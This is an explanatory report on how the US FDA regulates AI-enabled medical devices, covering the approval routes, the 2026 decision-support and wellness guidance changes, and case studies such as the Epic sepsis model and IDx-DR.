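# How the US Food and Drug Administration Regulates and Encourages AI in Medical Devices and Drug Development

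## What counts as a medical device, and how does the FDA let one onto the market?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether drugs and medical devices may be sold in the United States. A growing number of medical devices use artificial intelligence (AI), for example to mark a possible tumour on a scan or detect an abnormal heart rhythm in a recording. The FDA's public list of these devices starts with one from 1995 and had about 1,450 entries by June 2026, according to *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a short Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress. No separate statute covers AI devices, so the FDA reviews a program that reads X-rays under the same law as a ventilator or a pacemaker, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, using risk classes that date from 1976.

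### Intended use

The legal definition, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions; generally*, begins with a long list of objects (instrument, apparatus, machine, implant and so on, ending with any "similar or related article"). An object on the list is a device if its maker intends it "for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", for curing, treating, mitigating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or a function of the body. The definition also covers articles that the official pharmacopoeias list. It excludes any product that achieves its main purpose by chemical action in the body, or that the body has to metabolise. The definition of a drug has no matching exclusion and is so broad that, as Sarata pointed out in *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* (2023), every medical product the FDA regulates conceptually meets it, including devices.

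Whether software counts as a medical device depends almost entirely on its purpose. *FDA Oversight*, a brief for the Bipartisan Policy Center (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025), gives the example of an AI tool that transcribes a doctor's notes. If it only transcribes, it probably falls outside the FDA's authority. If it also suggests diagnoses or treatments, the agency could regulate those functions as a device, even if the underlying model is the same.

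Makers therefore have a good deal of control over whether they are making a device, since they write the labels and the advertisements. They do not have complete control. The FDA's *Step 1*, part of an online guide for software developers, equates intended use with the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. The evidence can be the company's own claims, the product's design, or the way the company distributes it. So a line in small print that an app is "not for diagnosis" would presumably count for little if the main screen displayed a probability of melanoma. The guide also tells developers to take a product one function at a time, which means that a single app can hold a regulated function next to an unregulated one. (Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition altogether in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016.)

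A maker also has to state the device's indications for use, meaning the disease or condition it addresses and the patients it is for. The FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* counts these as part of the intended use. For example, software whose general purpose is to help radiologists find disease on chest X-rays might be indicated for flagging suspected collapsed lung in adults. The FDA judges safety and effectiveness for the stated use, so a maker that states a narrower use has less to prove.

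Software can be a medical device itself or a component of one. A program that runs on an ordinary hospital computer and measures tumours on scans is *software as a medical device*, because it has a medical purpose and is not part of any medical hardware. A program inside a handheld ultrasound probe that helps the user capture a consistent image is *software in a medical device*. The legal tests are the same for both, but a company that sells only the tumour-measuring program usually has no control over the scanner that supplies its images, and cannot stop a hospital from replacing that scanner.

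The FDA regulates medical products, while the states license and discipline doctors. The Federation of State Medical Boards, quoted in Health Law Advisor's *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers*, traces this arrangement to the Tenth Amendment. Congress wrote the same division into the FDA's statute. Under the U.S. Code's *Practice of medicine* (2024), a practitioner may use a legally marketed device on a patient for any condition. A radiologist may therefore use software that the FDA authorised for adults on a 15-year-old's scan. The company may not advertise it for that purpose, because the same section leaves in place the ban on promoting unapproved uses. This division is easy to apply to a stethoscope but harder to apply to a program that recommends treatment, because the program does part of what a licensed doctor does.

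### Risk classes and controls

A device's risk class largely determines what its maker must do. The FDA has sorted devices into more than 1,700 generic types, each with a class, and a company normally starts by looking for the type that fits its product.

General controls apply to all three classes. They require manufacturers to register with the FDA, list their devices, follow good manufacturing practice and report adverse events, and they let the FDA ban a device or order a recall. Exemptions can be very specific. For example, the manual toothbrush has its own regulation listing which general controls its makers don't have to follow. General controls are enough for class I, the low-risk class that includes elastic bandages.

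Class II is for moderate risk. The stethoscope is in it, and so are most AI-enabled devices. Here the FDA adds special controls, which it usually writes for one type of device. The FDA's *Regulatory Controls* lists performance standards, patient registries, special labelling and requirements for particular data before sale, among others. Class III is for high risk: devices that support or sustain life, for example, or that may present an unreasonable risk of injury which the lighter controls cannot contain. Silicone breast implants are in class III, and most devices in it need premarket approval. (The risk labels are looser than they look. The FDA's own page describes class I as "low to moderate" and class II as "moderate to high", where the Congressional Research Service has plain "low" and "moderate".)

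The 1976 law automatically puts any type of device that was not on the market before that year into class III, even if it is harmless. The exception is a device equivalent to a type that was on the market before 1976 or has since been placed in class I or II. Almost any new kind of software therefore starts out in class III, which also includes breast implants.

### Three routes to market

Most class I devices and some class II devices need no review before sale. For the rest, the most common route is 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Act. The applicant must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. According to the Congressional Research Service, the comparison covers intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing.

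Imagine a company with AI software that marks suspected bleeding on head scans so that a radiologist looks at those scans first. A competitor already sells software for the same job. The review runs roughly like this:

1. The company names the competitor's product as its predicate, and the FDA checks that the product is legally on the market.
2. The FDA compares intended uses. Both products reorder a radiologist's queue, so they match. Had the newcomer claimed to rule out bleeding so that nobody need look at the scan, the comparison would have ended here.
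3. The FDA compares the technology. If it is the same, the devices are equivalent. Two AI models seldom are the same, since different companies train them on different scans.
4. Where the technology differs, the FDA considers whether the difference raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. In this case the questions are the old ones: how many bleeds does the software miss, and how many healthy scans does it push up the queue?
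5. The company supplies test results, perhaps from several hundred stored scans that experts have already read, to show that its software is as safe and effective as the predicate.

For AI, the burden tends to fall on the last step. Sandalow and colleagues describe 510(k) as the fastest and least burdensome route, often involving no clinical trial. Its standard is relative, so a device that matches a mediocre predicate passes and may then serve as the predicate for the next applicant.

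De Novo classification is for low-risk or moderate-risk devices with no comparable device already on the market. Say the same company develops software that estimates the likelihood of heart failure from a recording of the patient's voice, for a doctor to confirm with an ordinary test, and that nobody sells anything similar. The 1976 rule would put it in class III. Under a procedure that Congress created in 1997, the company can ask the FDA to move it to class I or II. If it proposes class II, it must also propose special controls and explain how they would keep the device safe. Until 2012 a company had to file a 510(k) and be turned down before it could ask; now it can apply directly. If the FDA grants the request, the company can sell its product, and the decision creates a new device type, so the next voice-analysis company can file a 510(k) with the first product as its predicate. The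 FDA created such a type for genetic risk tests, which the company 23andMe pioneered. It put them in class II, attached extensive labelling rules, and exempted some later tests from 510(k) review.

Premarket approval is the demanding route, used for class III devices. An implant that used an AI model to decide when to shock a patient's heart would need it. The company would have to produce clinical evidence that the device itself is safe and effective, and similarity to an older implant would not be enough. Few AI devices have come to market this way.

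Strictly, the FDA "clears" a device under 510(k), "grants" a De Novo request and "approves" a device only through premarket approval, while "authorises" covers all three. People outside the agency use these terms less precisely. Sandalow and colleagues, for example, caption a chart of AI devices as the FDA's list of "approved" ones, although the FDA cleared most of the devices on it. A reader who sees "FDA approved" on a company's website therefore cannot tell how much evidence the agency reviewed.

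The FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health handles most of this work. The Center for Drug Evaluation and Research regulates human drugs, and it deals with AI when a company has used AI to produce some of the evidence in a drug application. The Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research regulates biological products and helps with some devices. When a product combines a drug with a device, the FDA assigns it to a centre based mainly on whether the drug or the device produces the product's most important effect.

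### Which documents bind

The FDA publishes a lot about AI, but much of it is not legally binding. Statutes bind both companies and the agency, and only Congress can change them. Regulations, which include most device classifications, are also binding. The FDA issues them under powers given to it by statute, usually after inviting public comment. Final guidance is not binding. It describes how the agency currently thinks a company can satisfy the law, and a company may take a different approach that also does so. Few will want to, since they would have to persuade reviewers who work from the guidance.

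A draft guidance is a proposal for comment, which the FDA may rewrite or never finish. A discussion paper comes earlier, when the agency presents ideas and asks questions without committing to anything. The predetermined change control plan, in which a maker lists future changes for the FDA to authorise in advance, has appeared in several of these forms. The FDA raised the idea in 2019, Congress added it to the Act in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in August 2025.

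Executive Order 14434, a presidential instruction to federal agencies dated 29 September 2026, directs them to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The FDA (2026) has used the new terms in new documents since 16 November. The new terms refer to the same technologies, existing guidance stands as written, and manufacturers have no new duties. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) reported in December that some agencies still used "AI".

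### Measuring accuracy

The test results in an application for a diagnostic device usually include sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test leaves alone. Take 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, and a test that scores 90% on both:

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 90 | 180 |
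| Not flagged | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The test catches 90 of the 100 ill patients and misses 10. It also flags 10% of the 900 healthy people, which is another 90. A doctor looking at a flagged patient wants to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who are ill. Here it is 90 out of 180, so half the flags are wrong.

Positive predictive value depends on what share of the patients tested are ill. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients are ill, the same test gives 9 true alarms and 99 false ones, and its positive predictive value drops to about 8%, even though its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. A maker can raise one of these and lower the other by changing how suspicious a scan must look before the software raises an alarm, but the positive predictive value still depends on the patient mix at any setting. This is one reason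 the indications for use should include the patient population.

### One review, many changes

The Congressional Research Service describes the scheme as an evaluation at a single point in time, based on the assumption that the device will stay much the same afterwards. That is true of stethoscopes, but software companies expect to retrain their models, fix faults and support new scanners. A significant change generally requires another submission to the FDA unless a change control plan already covers it.

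Software can also perform worse without being changed. Suppose the company with the bleed detector never changes its model, but a hospital that uses it starts scanning many more people with minor head injuries. If the rate of bleeding among scanned patients falls from 100 in 1,000 to 10 in 1,000, the share of alarms that are correct falls from a half to a twelfth, on the figures above. If the hospital also buys a scanner whose images differ from those in the original test, the software may begin to miss bleeds it used to catch. Because the company has changed nothing, it has no new submission to make, and the FDA finished its review before any of this happened.

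## Which medical AI does the FDA not review?

Much of the AI that doctors and patients use never goes through 510(k), De Novo or premarket approval. Some of it is outside the FDA's authority because Congress removed it from the legal definition of a device. Other products are or may be devices, but the FDA has said it does not intend to enforce the requirements for them. This policy, called enforcement discretion, can cover everything from registration and premarket review to adverse event reporting. The FDA can end it by revising a guidance, but only Congress can repeal a statutory exclusion. In January 2026 the FDA extended enforcement discretion to more decision-support software and more wearables.

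### What Congress took out of the definition

The U.S. Congress' *21st Century Cures Act* of 2016 excludes five kinds of software function, according to what the maker intends them for:

- running a health facility, for example billing, appointments and stock control;
- encouraging a healthy lifestyle, with no connection to diagnosing or treating a disease;
- keeping electronic patient records, if health professionals created or reviewed them, the records system has federal certification, and the function does not interpret them;
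- storing, transferring or displaying test results without interpreting them;
- supporting a health professional's decisions, under conditions described below.

The FDA does not review software that only stores medical records and test results as "the equivalent of a paper medical chart," but software that analyzes them for signs of disease may be a medical device.

Congress also let the FDA bring some excluded software functions back under regulation. The agency can do this by order for records, test results and decision support if it finds that using the software "would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". It must first publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment. This procedure does not cover administrative or lifestyle software, but another clause preserves the FDA's power over any software risky enough for class III.

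Congress asked for a report every two years on how the excluded software affects patients. The first, the FDA's *Report on Non-Device Software Functions* (2018), found more benefits than risks. This is weak evidence, because the FDA counted studies regardless of their quality and looked only at the period up to July 2018. It had three adverse event reports for administrative software, including one about a death that it could not link to the software. Makers of non-devices don't have to file such reports, so we would expect few of them even if the software were causing harm.

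### Four criteria for decision support

Clinical decision support is software that gives a health professional information or recommendations about a patient's care. It stays outside the device definition only if it meets all four of the criteria that the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor. The FDA notes that it has regulated software of this kind for many years. A doctor can also judge a potassium level of 4.0 more easily than the electrical reading from which software calculated it.
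2. It works with medical information, meaning facts about the patient whose relevance to care is well understood, or established sources such as practice guidelines. The doctor then starts from material that doctors already know how to weigh.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, and does not replace or direct that person's judgement. Software that makes recommendations to patients fails, because no professional stands between the advice and the decision.
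4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the software. The FDA recommends that makers describe the inputs, the algorithm, the data behind it and the validation results in plain language, and that the software point out missing data. Software for urgent decisions fails here, because the user has no time to check it.

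Whether the FDA treats measurements as information or a pattern depends partly on how often they are taken. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is information, while the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. The FDA also treats hourly pulse and oxygen readings as a pattern, even when the software takes them from the patient's record.

### What changed in January 2026

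The FDA's earlier guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (September 2022), defined a recommendation narrowly. A tool did not qualify if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options, produced a risk score for a disease, or addressed an urgent decision. The Act does not explicitly state any of these conditions. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had gone beyond the statute and was holding back useful software. The agency defended its position in January 2025, when it denied a citizen petition, but relaxed parts of it a year later, as the National Law Review noted.

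| Product | Before January 2026 | Since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives one recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate | Device | Enforcement discretion |
| Predicts future heart disease from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts | Device | Enforcement discretion |
| Predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours | Device | Device |
| Drafts a diagnostic conclusion from a radiologist's written findings | Device | Enforcement discretion |
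| Does the same, but analyses the scan itself | Device | Device |
| Estimates blood pressure with an optical wrist sensor, for wellness only | Device | Enforcement discretion |

Decision support qualifies for enforcement discretion only if it meets the other criteria. The FDA still holds that software that gives a single specific answer is a device, but has said it won't act when only one answer is appropriate. It also made some smaller changes. Information no longer has to be the sort that commonly comes up in a clinical conversation, if accepted sources support its relevance. Makers can also match the detail of their explanations to the user and put the most useful facts first.

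Software for urgent decisions hardly benefits from the change. The FDA removed urgency from its interpretation of "recommendation" but kept it in the criterion about independent review, so such software now fails one criterion instead of two. The agency missed a couple of references and had to reissue the document on 29 January. Covington's conclusion that the FDA had kept its overall approach seems fair, as does the Congressional Research Service's description of the 2026 updates as "somewhat deregulatory".

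The new policy is hard to apply to borderline cases. Among the FDA's examples, a tool that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant qualifies for enforcement discretion, but one that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours does not. A developer whose model predicts an event two weeks ahead has to guess whether it qualifies. The developer also decides, at least at first, whether only one option is "clinically appropriate".

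### A wearable that estimates blood pressure

The lifestyle exclusion covers software but not hardware such as wristbands. So since 2016 the FDA has used enforcement discretion for low-risk wellness products, meaning those that do not pierce the skin, are not implants and use no technology that is dangerous without regulatory controls.

Blood pressure estimates did not qualify until this year. In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, whose fitness band estimated its wearer's blood pressure. Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Gets FDA Warning on Blood Pressure Feature Marketing* (2025) reports that the agency considered such a measurement "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the company claims it is for. WHOOP replied that it intended the feature for wellness only.

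Karow, in *WHOOP, There It Is*, criticized both the FDA and WHOOP. Karow argued that the FDA's logic would make a bathroom scale a medical device, since weight is inherently associated with obesity. But WHOOP had advertised "medical-grade" insights and sold the feature in the same subscription tier as functions the FDA had cleared. Aktiia and Apple obtained 510(k) clearance that year for features that measure blood pressure or warn of hypertension.

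The FDA then changed its policy. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that a non-invasive product can now report blood pressure as a wellness feature if it is intended strictly for wellness and meets further conditions. In June 2026 the agency closed the case with a letter, the FDA's *WHOOP, Inc* (2026). The letter, which applies only to WHOOP's product, confirmed that the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for the feature as WHOOP has modified it.

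The conditions mostly concern wording. At an FDA town hall for industry, officials explained that a product may not name a disease, claim clinical accuracy or recommend treatment, though it may suggest that the wearer see a doctor. For example, a resting heart rate of 100 beats per minute is an accepted clinical threshold for tachycardia, an abnormally fast heartbeat. A wristband may send a notification when the wearer's resting heart rate reaches that threshold, but the message may not include the number or the word "tachycardia".

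The rules on accuracy are looser. The maker has to validate the values, but the officials said there were "no specific requirements for validation" and that the agency might ask for a summary if the company had not published its results. A shopper could therefore find two wristbands that display blood pressure, only one of which has test results that the FDA has reviewed. Someone with untreated hypertension who gets a falsely normal reading may put off seeing a doctor, even if the box describes the product as a wellness aid.

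### A note-taker, a treatment ranker and a chatbot

An AI note-taker that only transcribes a consultation has no medical purpose, so it needs no exclusion. If it also summarises the conversation, it probably still avoids review, since the FDA accepts patient summaries as a form of decision support that can meet the criteria. If it adds a diagnosis that the doctor never mentioned, it has to meet all four criteria to avoid review. If it analysed the sound of the patient's cough to detect bronchitis, it would plainly be a device, because it would be analysing a signal. The unclear cases lie between summarising and interpreting. For example, a summary that leaves out the patient's remark about chest pain could do serious harm without recommending anything.

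Whether a tool that ranks treatments counts as a device can depend on what it shows the doctor. In one FDA example, a tool ranks cancer drugs by searching a database of clinical studies for similar patients. It is not a device because it gives the doctor the full study reports, shows which studies best match the patient and lists the drugs' warnings. In a nearly identical example, a tool that ranks depression treatments is a device because it withholds the full reports and doesn't identify the closest studies. The type of input matters too. A tool that suggests lung cancer drugs can fall outside the device definition if the doctor types in the result of an authorised genetic test, but a tool that reads the patient's genetic sequence file directly is a device.

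A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT is the most disputed case. If someone who is not a health professional asks one whether a headache and a stiff neck are dangerous, the decision-support exclusion cannot apply because it does not cover software for such users. Whether the chatbot is a device still depends on its intended use. A company can argue that it sells a tool for any subject, like a search engine, and that users choose to ask medical questions. That argument is weaker if the company advertises the chatbot's medical knowledge or builds features for health questions.

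The FDA's leadership has shown little interest in testing the point. In a January 2026 television interview quoted by Pharmaceutical Executive (2026), Commissioner Marty Makary said of ChatGPT and Google that "we're not going to outrun that lion". He added that the agency would not shut down such a product over one inaccurate result but would guard against major safety concerns. An interview carries less weight than guidance, so a later commissioner could take another view. For now, a company that sells a dedicated symptom checker to patients has to consider device law, while a general chatbot can give the same answer to far more people without review.

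### Sepsis alarms and the Epic model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Software that searches patients' records for signs of sepsis and alerts staff is a device under both the 2022 and the 2026 guidance, because it gives a specific diagnostic output for an urgent decision. Discoveries in Health Policy's *FDA Releases Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) reported "shock" among some experts at this classification. Hospitals had by then been using such software for years.

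The best-known example is a model released in 2018 by Epic Systems, which sells electronic record systems to hospitals. The model uses each patient's record to score their risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, though no regulator had reviewed it.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation, which is a test by people other than the developer on patients whose data the developer had not used. They compared the model's scores with what happened in about 38,000 stays at the university's hospital. The model's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) was 0.63. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. At the usual alert setting, the model flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis (its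 sensitivity), and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis (its positive predictive value). *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study in two Houston emergency departments, also cites these two percentages.

Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies, with more than 900,000 patients or stays, and found an AUC of 0.65. That is well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had told its customers to expect, based on three sites, though results varied so much between hospitals that the average is a poor guide to any one of them.

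The model's use of antibiotic orders as an input was probably one weakness. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so an alarm that follows the order adds little. In 2022, Epic released a second version that addressed this and that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

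It still raised many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital cannot simply copy another's setting. The 60% also excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. The researchers left them out on Epic's advice, and at Michigan they made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they are counted as missed, sensitivity there drops to about 42%.

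According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, and more than 100 health organisations were still using the old one.

Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis, did go through FDA review. It combines 22 measurements, including blood markers of infection, into a risk score, and the FDA granted its De Novo request in April 2024. FDA review does not guarantee that the software will work equally well in every hospital, and the spread in Epic's results is a reason for buyers to be cautious. But Prenosis had to submit clinical evidence for the FDA to examine before the first sale, whereas the Michigan results on Epic's model came three years after its release.

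### Was the loosening justified?

Much of the case for the 2026 changes rests on the wording of the Act. Congress exempted software that provides "recommendations", and it is a stretch to read that as excluding a tool that recommends only one thing. Under the old rule, if a patient's allergies and symptoms left only one suitable antibiotic, a developer who wanted to avoid device regulation had to list unsuitable ones as well. The changes also left the FDA with authority over the software most likely to kill someone quickly, including urgent alarms and nearly everything that reads scans.

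One procedural objection, raised in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), is that the FDA issued both guidances without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. A more serious problem is that developers classify their own products. If a developer wrongly decides that its software doesn't need FDA review, the agency may not find out until a patient is harmed, if at all.

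The exemption for decision support also assumes that doctors can check a recommendation. They can do this when software matches patients to guidelines. If it suggests a drug because a guideline recommends it for the patient's kidney failure, the doctor can read the guideline. For a statistical model that combines dozens of facts, the maker can disclose the training data, the average accuracy and the variables that most influenced a score. This helps a doctor decide how far to trust the model in general, but it doesn't let the doctor work out whether the score for a particular patient is right. A large language model can write a persuasive justification for its answer, but that text may not reflect how the model reached the answer.

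The criterion also does not require anyone to do the checking. The maker must intend to enable a review, and the FDA suggests testing whether users can follow the explanation only "in some cases". A busy doctor may never open the explanation, and people tend to over-rely on automated suggestions (automation bias).

When the FDA does not review a tool, the buyer is left to test it. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to validate the Epic model on their own patients before relying on it, and note that health systems commonly install sepsis prediction tools without doing so. Unlike large university hospitals, small rural ones probably lack the statisticians to do this.

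## What has the FDA authorised, and how strong is the evidence?

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after an update on 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, also puts the total above 1,600. The Congressional Research Service counted about 1,450 in June. The increase of about 160 probably covers the six months since March, because the FDA adds devices in batches, and the latest batch dated from 4 March when MedTech Dive, a trade publication, downloaded the list in May. At the 2025 rate, six months would add about that many devices.

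### Thirty years of authorisations

*Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) gives the fullest breakdown, covering all 1,430 authorisations on the FDA's list up to the end of 2025.

| Period | Authorisations | Average per year | Radiology's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2015 | 42 | 2 | 36% |
| 2016–2019 | 190 | 48 | 62% |
| 2020–2022 | 406 | 135 | 85% |
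| 2023–2025 | 792 | 264 | 78% |

More than half of the authorisations date from the last three years of the period, including 331 from 2025. Of the devices, 1,376 (96%) came through 510(k) clearance, 37 through De Novo classification and 17 through premarket approval.

Radiology accounts for 1,094 of the 1,430, followed by cardiovascular medicine with 136 and neurology with 65. Pathology has nine, and psychiatry has none, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. These labels refer to the FDA panel that handles the device, so a stroke alert sent to an emergency doctor's phone can still count as radiology. Lee and Youn offer two plausible reasons for the imbalance. Hospitals began storing scans in a standard digital format in the 1980s and 1990s, so developers had far more scans to train on than, say, microscope slides. Companies that make scanners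 also had an obvious reason to add AI to them: 93% of the authorisations held by large, established manufacturers are in radiology, compared with 72% of those held by start-ups.

Most of these products help produce, process or read images. Lee and Youn could identify the type of scan for 629 of the radiology entries. CT was the most common (200), followed by ultrasound (124) and MRI (109). Another 465 entries were general software for processing or managing images. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, a census that runs into 2026, found that a substantial share of authorisations are now for AI built into imaging equipment, mostly from a few large manufacturers. An entry on the list may therefore be a program that looks for cancer or a new scanner that uses AI to sharpen its images.

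Each entry on the list is an authorisation rather than a product, so if a company gets a new clearance for version 2 of its software, version 2 has its own entry. An entry also does not mean that any hospital has bought the device.

### Why the list is incomplete

The FDA compiles its list of AI devices mainly by searching the public summaries of its decisions for AI-related terms, and also by using classification codes. The list will probably omit a scanner if its summary doesn't mention its AI component. The FDA has warned that the list is not "exhaustive or comprehensive". The list also excludes software that the agency never reviewed, such as Epic's sepsis model.

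The FDA can be slow to update the list. It did not update the list between September 2024 and July 2025 (Lenz, 2025, *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*), then added 211 devices at once (Carey, *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*). The delay caused at least one study to undercount authorisations. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) counted 168 for 2024, using the list from May 2025, which still lacked devices cleared after late September 2024. The study's percentages are still useful.

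The list also does not show which devices are built on large language models or other foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks). In July 2025 the FDA said it would explore ways to tag these devices.

### IDx-DR, a device tested where doctors would use it

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, and patients can lose their sight if it goes undetected. IDx-DR is software that looks for the disease in photographs of the eye. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo route in April 2018, making it the first authorised AI device to detect the disease without a specialist reading the photographs. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), staff in an ordinary clinic take the photographs with a particular camera and upload them to a server. The software then recommends either referring the patient to an eye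 specialist or screening again in 12 months.

An error here could easily go unnoticed, because a patient who wrongly gets the second answer goes home for a year without a doctor having looked at the pictures. The company, IDx, therefore needed better evidence than a good score on old photographs.

It ran a prospective trial, recruiting patients before collecting their images, in the kind of place where the device would be used. More than 900 adults with diabetes took part. *IDx-DR for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, a review for family doctors, gives results for 819 adults with no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at 10 primary care practices. A specialist reading centre at the University of Wisconsin–Madison graded the severity of each patient's disease using an established research protocol, and the software was judged against these grades. The company had fixed the sensitivity and specificity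 that the software had to beat in advance, so it could not lower them after seeing the results. The software beat all of these thresholds, according to the University of Iowa (2018).

Of the 819 patients, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software detected 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87% (95% confidence interval 82% to 92%). Its specificity was 90% (87% to 92%), so it wrongly referred about 65 of the 621 patients with mild or no retinopathy. On these figures, roughly 73% of referrals were correct, and about 4% of the patients advised to return in a year had more than mild retinopathy.

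When the FDA granted the request, it created a new class II device type, the "retinal diagnostic software device", with special controls. Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes FDA records, reproduces some of these controls. Makers must document their software testing on the basis of a comprehensive hazard analysis and describe their performance tests to users, including which patients they tested and in what clinical setting.

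Rivals could now use 510(k), with IDx-DR or a descendant as the predicate, but they still needed substantial evidence. Eyenuk, whose EyeArt software the FDA cleared in August 2020, ran a prospective trial with 655 participants. AEYE Health, whose software was cleared in November 2022, tested it on 531 people. Sensitivity was 93%, against a preset threshold of 82%, and specificity was 91%, against a threshold of 87%. A 510(k) clearance can therefore rest on strong evidence if the first device of its type set a high standard.

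IDx is now called Digital Diagnostics, and its product is called LumineticsCore. Updates to the product have needed much less evidence than the original. The FDA cleared one in June 2021 with no new clinical data, based on software tests and a study showing that untrained operators could take good enough photographs. For version 2.3, cleared in June 2022, the company ran the new software on images from the original trial and got almost the same accuracy as before. This approach is sensible, since a new trial for every update would take years. But each time a developer tests on the same images, it learns a little more about them, so a good score becomes weaker evidence of how the software will perform on new patients.

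### A typical radiology clearance

Most radiology software is instead tested on existing patient data before it reaches the market. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the public summaries of 691 AI devices authorised up to July 2023, three-quarters of them in radiology. Among devices whose summaries stated how the data were collected, 83% were tested only on retrospective data. Tests had a median of 300 patients and a median of four sites.

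On these figures, the maker of the imaginary bleed detector would test it on about 300 expert-read scans from four hospitals. This is a standalone study, which measures the software by itself. Some companies also run a reader study, in which radiologists read the same scans with and without the software's help. A reader study is closer to real use, though radiologists may behave differently in a study than at the end of a night shift.

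Using old scans is not a problem in itself. A stored scan doesn't change in three years, and a company can collect a hundred scans of rare bleeds from an archive, whereas a prospective trial might take years to find that many. A miss by the software also matters less than a miss by IDx-DR if a radiologist will read every scan.

Someone has to choose the scans for a retrospective test. If the company leaves out blurred images, or cases on which its experts disagreed, both sensitivity and specificity will look better than they would in a hospital that has to deal with every patient. A retrospective test also cannot show whether staff will use the software properly or whether anyone will act on its alerts. IDx-DR's trial at least tested whether staff could use the software properly, because the clinics took the photographs.

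Speed alone gives manufacturers an incentive to use the 510(k) route. In Almarie and colleagues' sample, the FDA took a median of 151 days to clear a 510(k) device and 372 days to grant a De Novo request.

### How far a chain of predicates can stretch

A predicate usually has a predicate of its own. For example, a program cleared long before deep learning might let a radiologist measure a lung nodule by drawing round it with a mouse. The next company's program draws the outline automatically, and the radiologist corrects it. A third replaces the drawing method with an AI model, and a fourth extends the model to low-dose scans. All four programs have the same intended use, and each company has compared its product with the one before. But because the first company never had to show that its measurements were accurate enough for doctors to base treatment on them, the later companies haven't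 had to either.

Accuracy can also decline along a chain of predicates. Suppose the first AI device has a sensitivity of 92% and each successor scores two percentage points lower than its predicate, a difference that would be hard to distinguish from chance in a test on 300 patients. The fifth successor would have a sensitivity of 82%. This example is hypothetical, and nobody has documented such a decline in a real chain. A reviewer could prevent it by comparing a new device with earlier devices in the chain as well as its immediate predicate.

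Almarie and colleagues traced the primary predicates of 155 AI devices that the FDA cleared in 2024. Of the 141 different predicates, 137 had themselves come through 510(k) and four through De Novo. Their median age was 2.2 years, so a chain of predicates can add five generations in about 11 years. Fifty of the 141 were apparently not AI devices. That number may be too high, because the researchers treated a predicate as non-AI if it was missing from the FDA's list, which is incomplete. Still, Lin and colleagues cite an earlier study that similarly found that about a third of the AI devices cleared through 510(k) descended from devices without AI.

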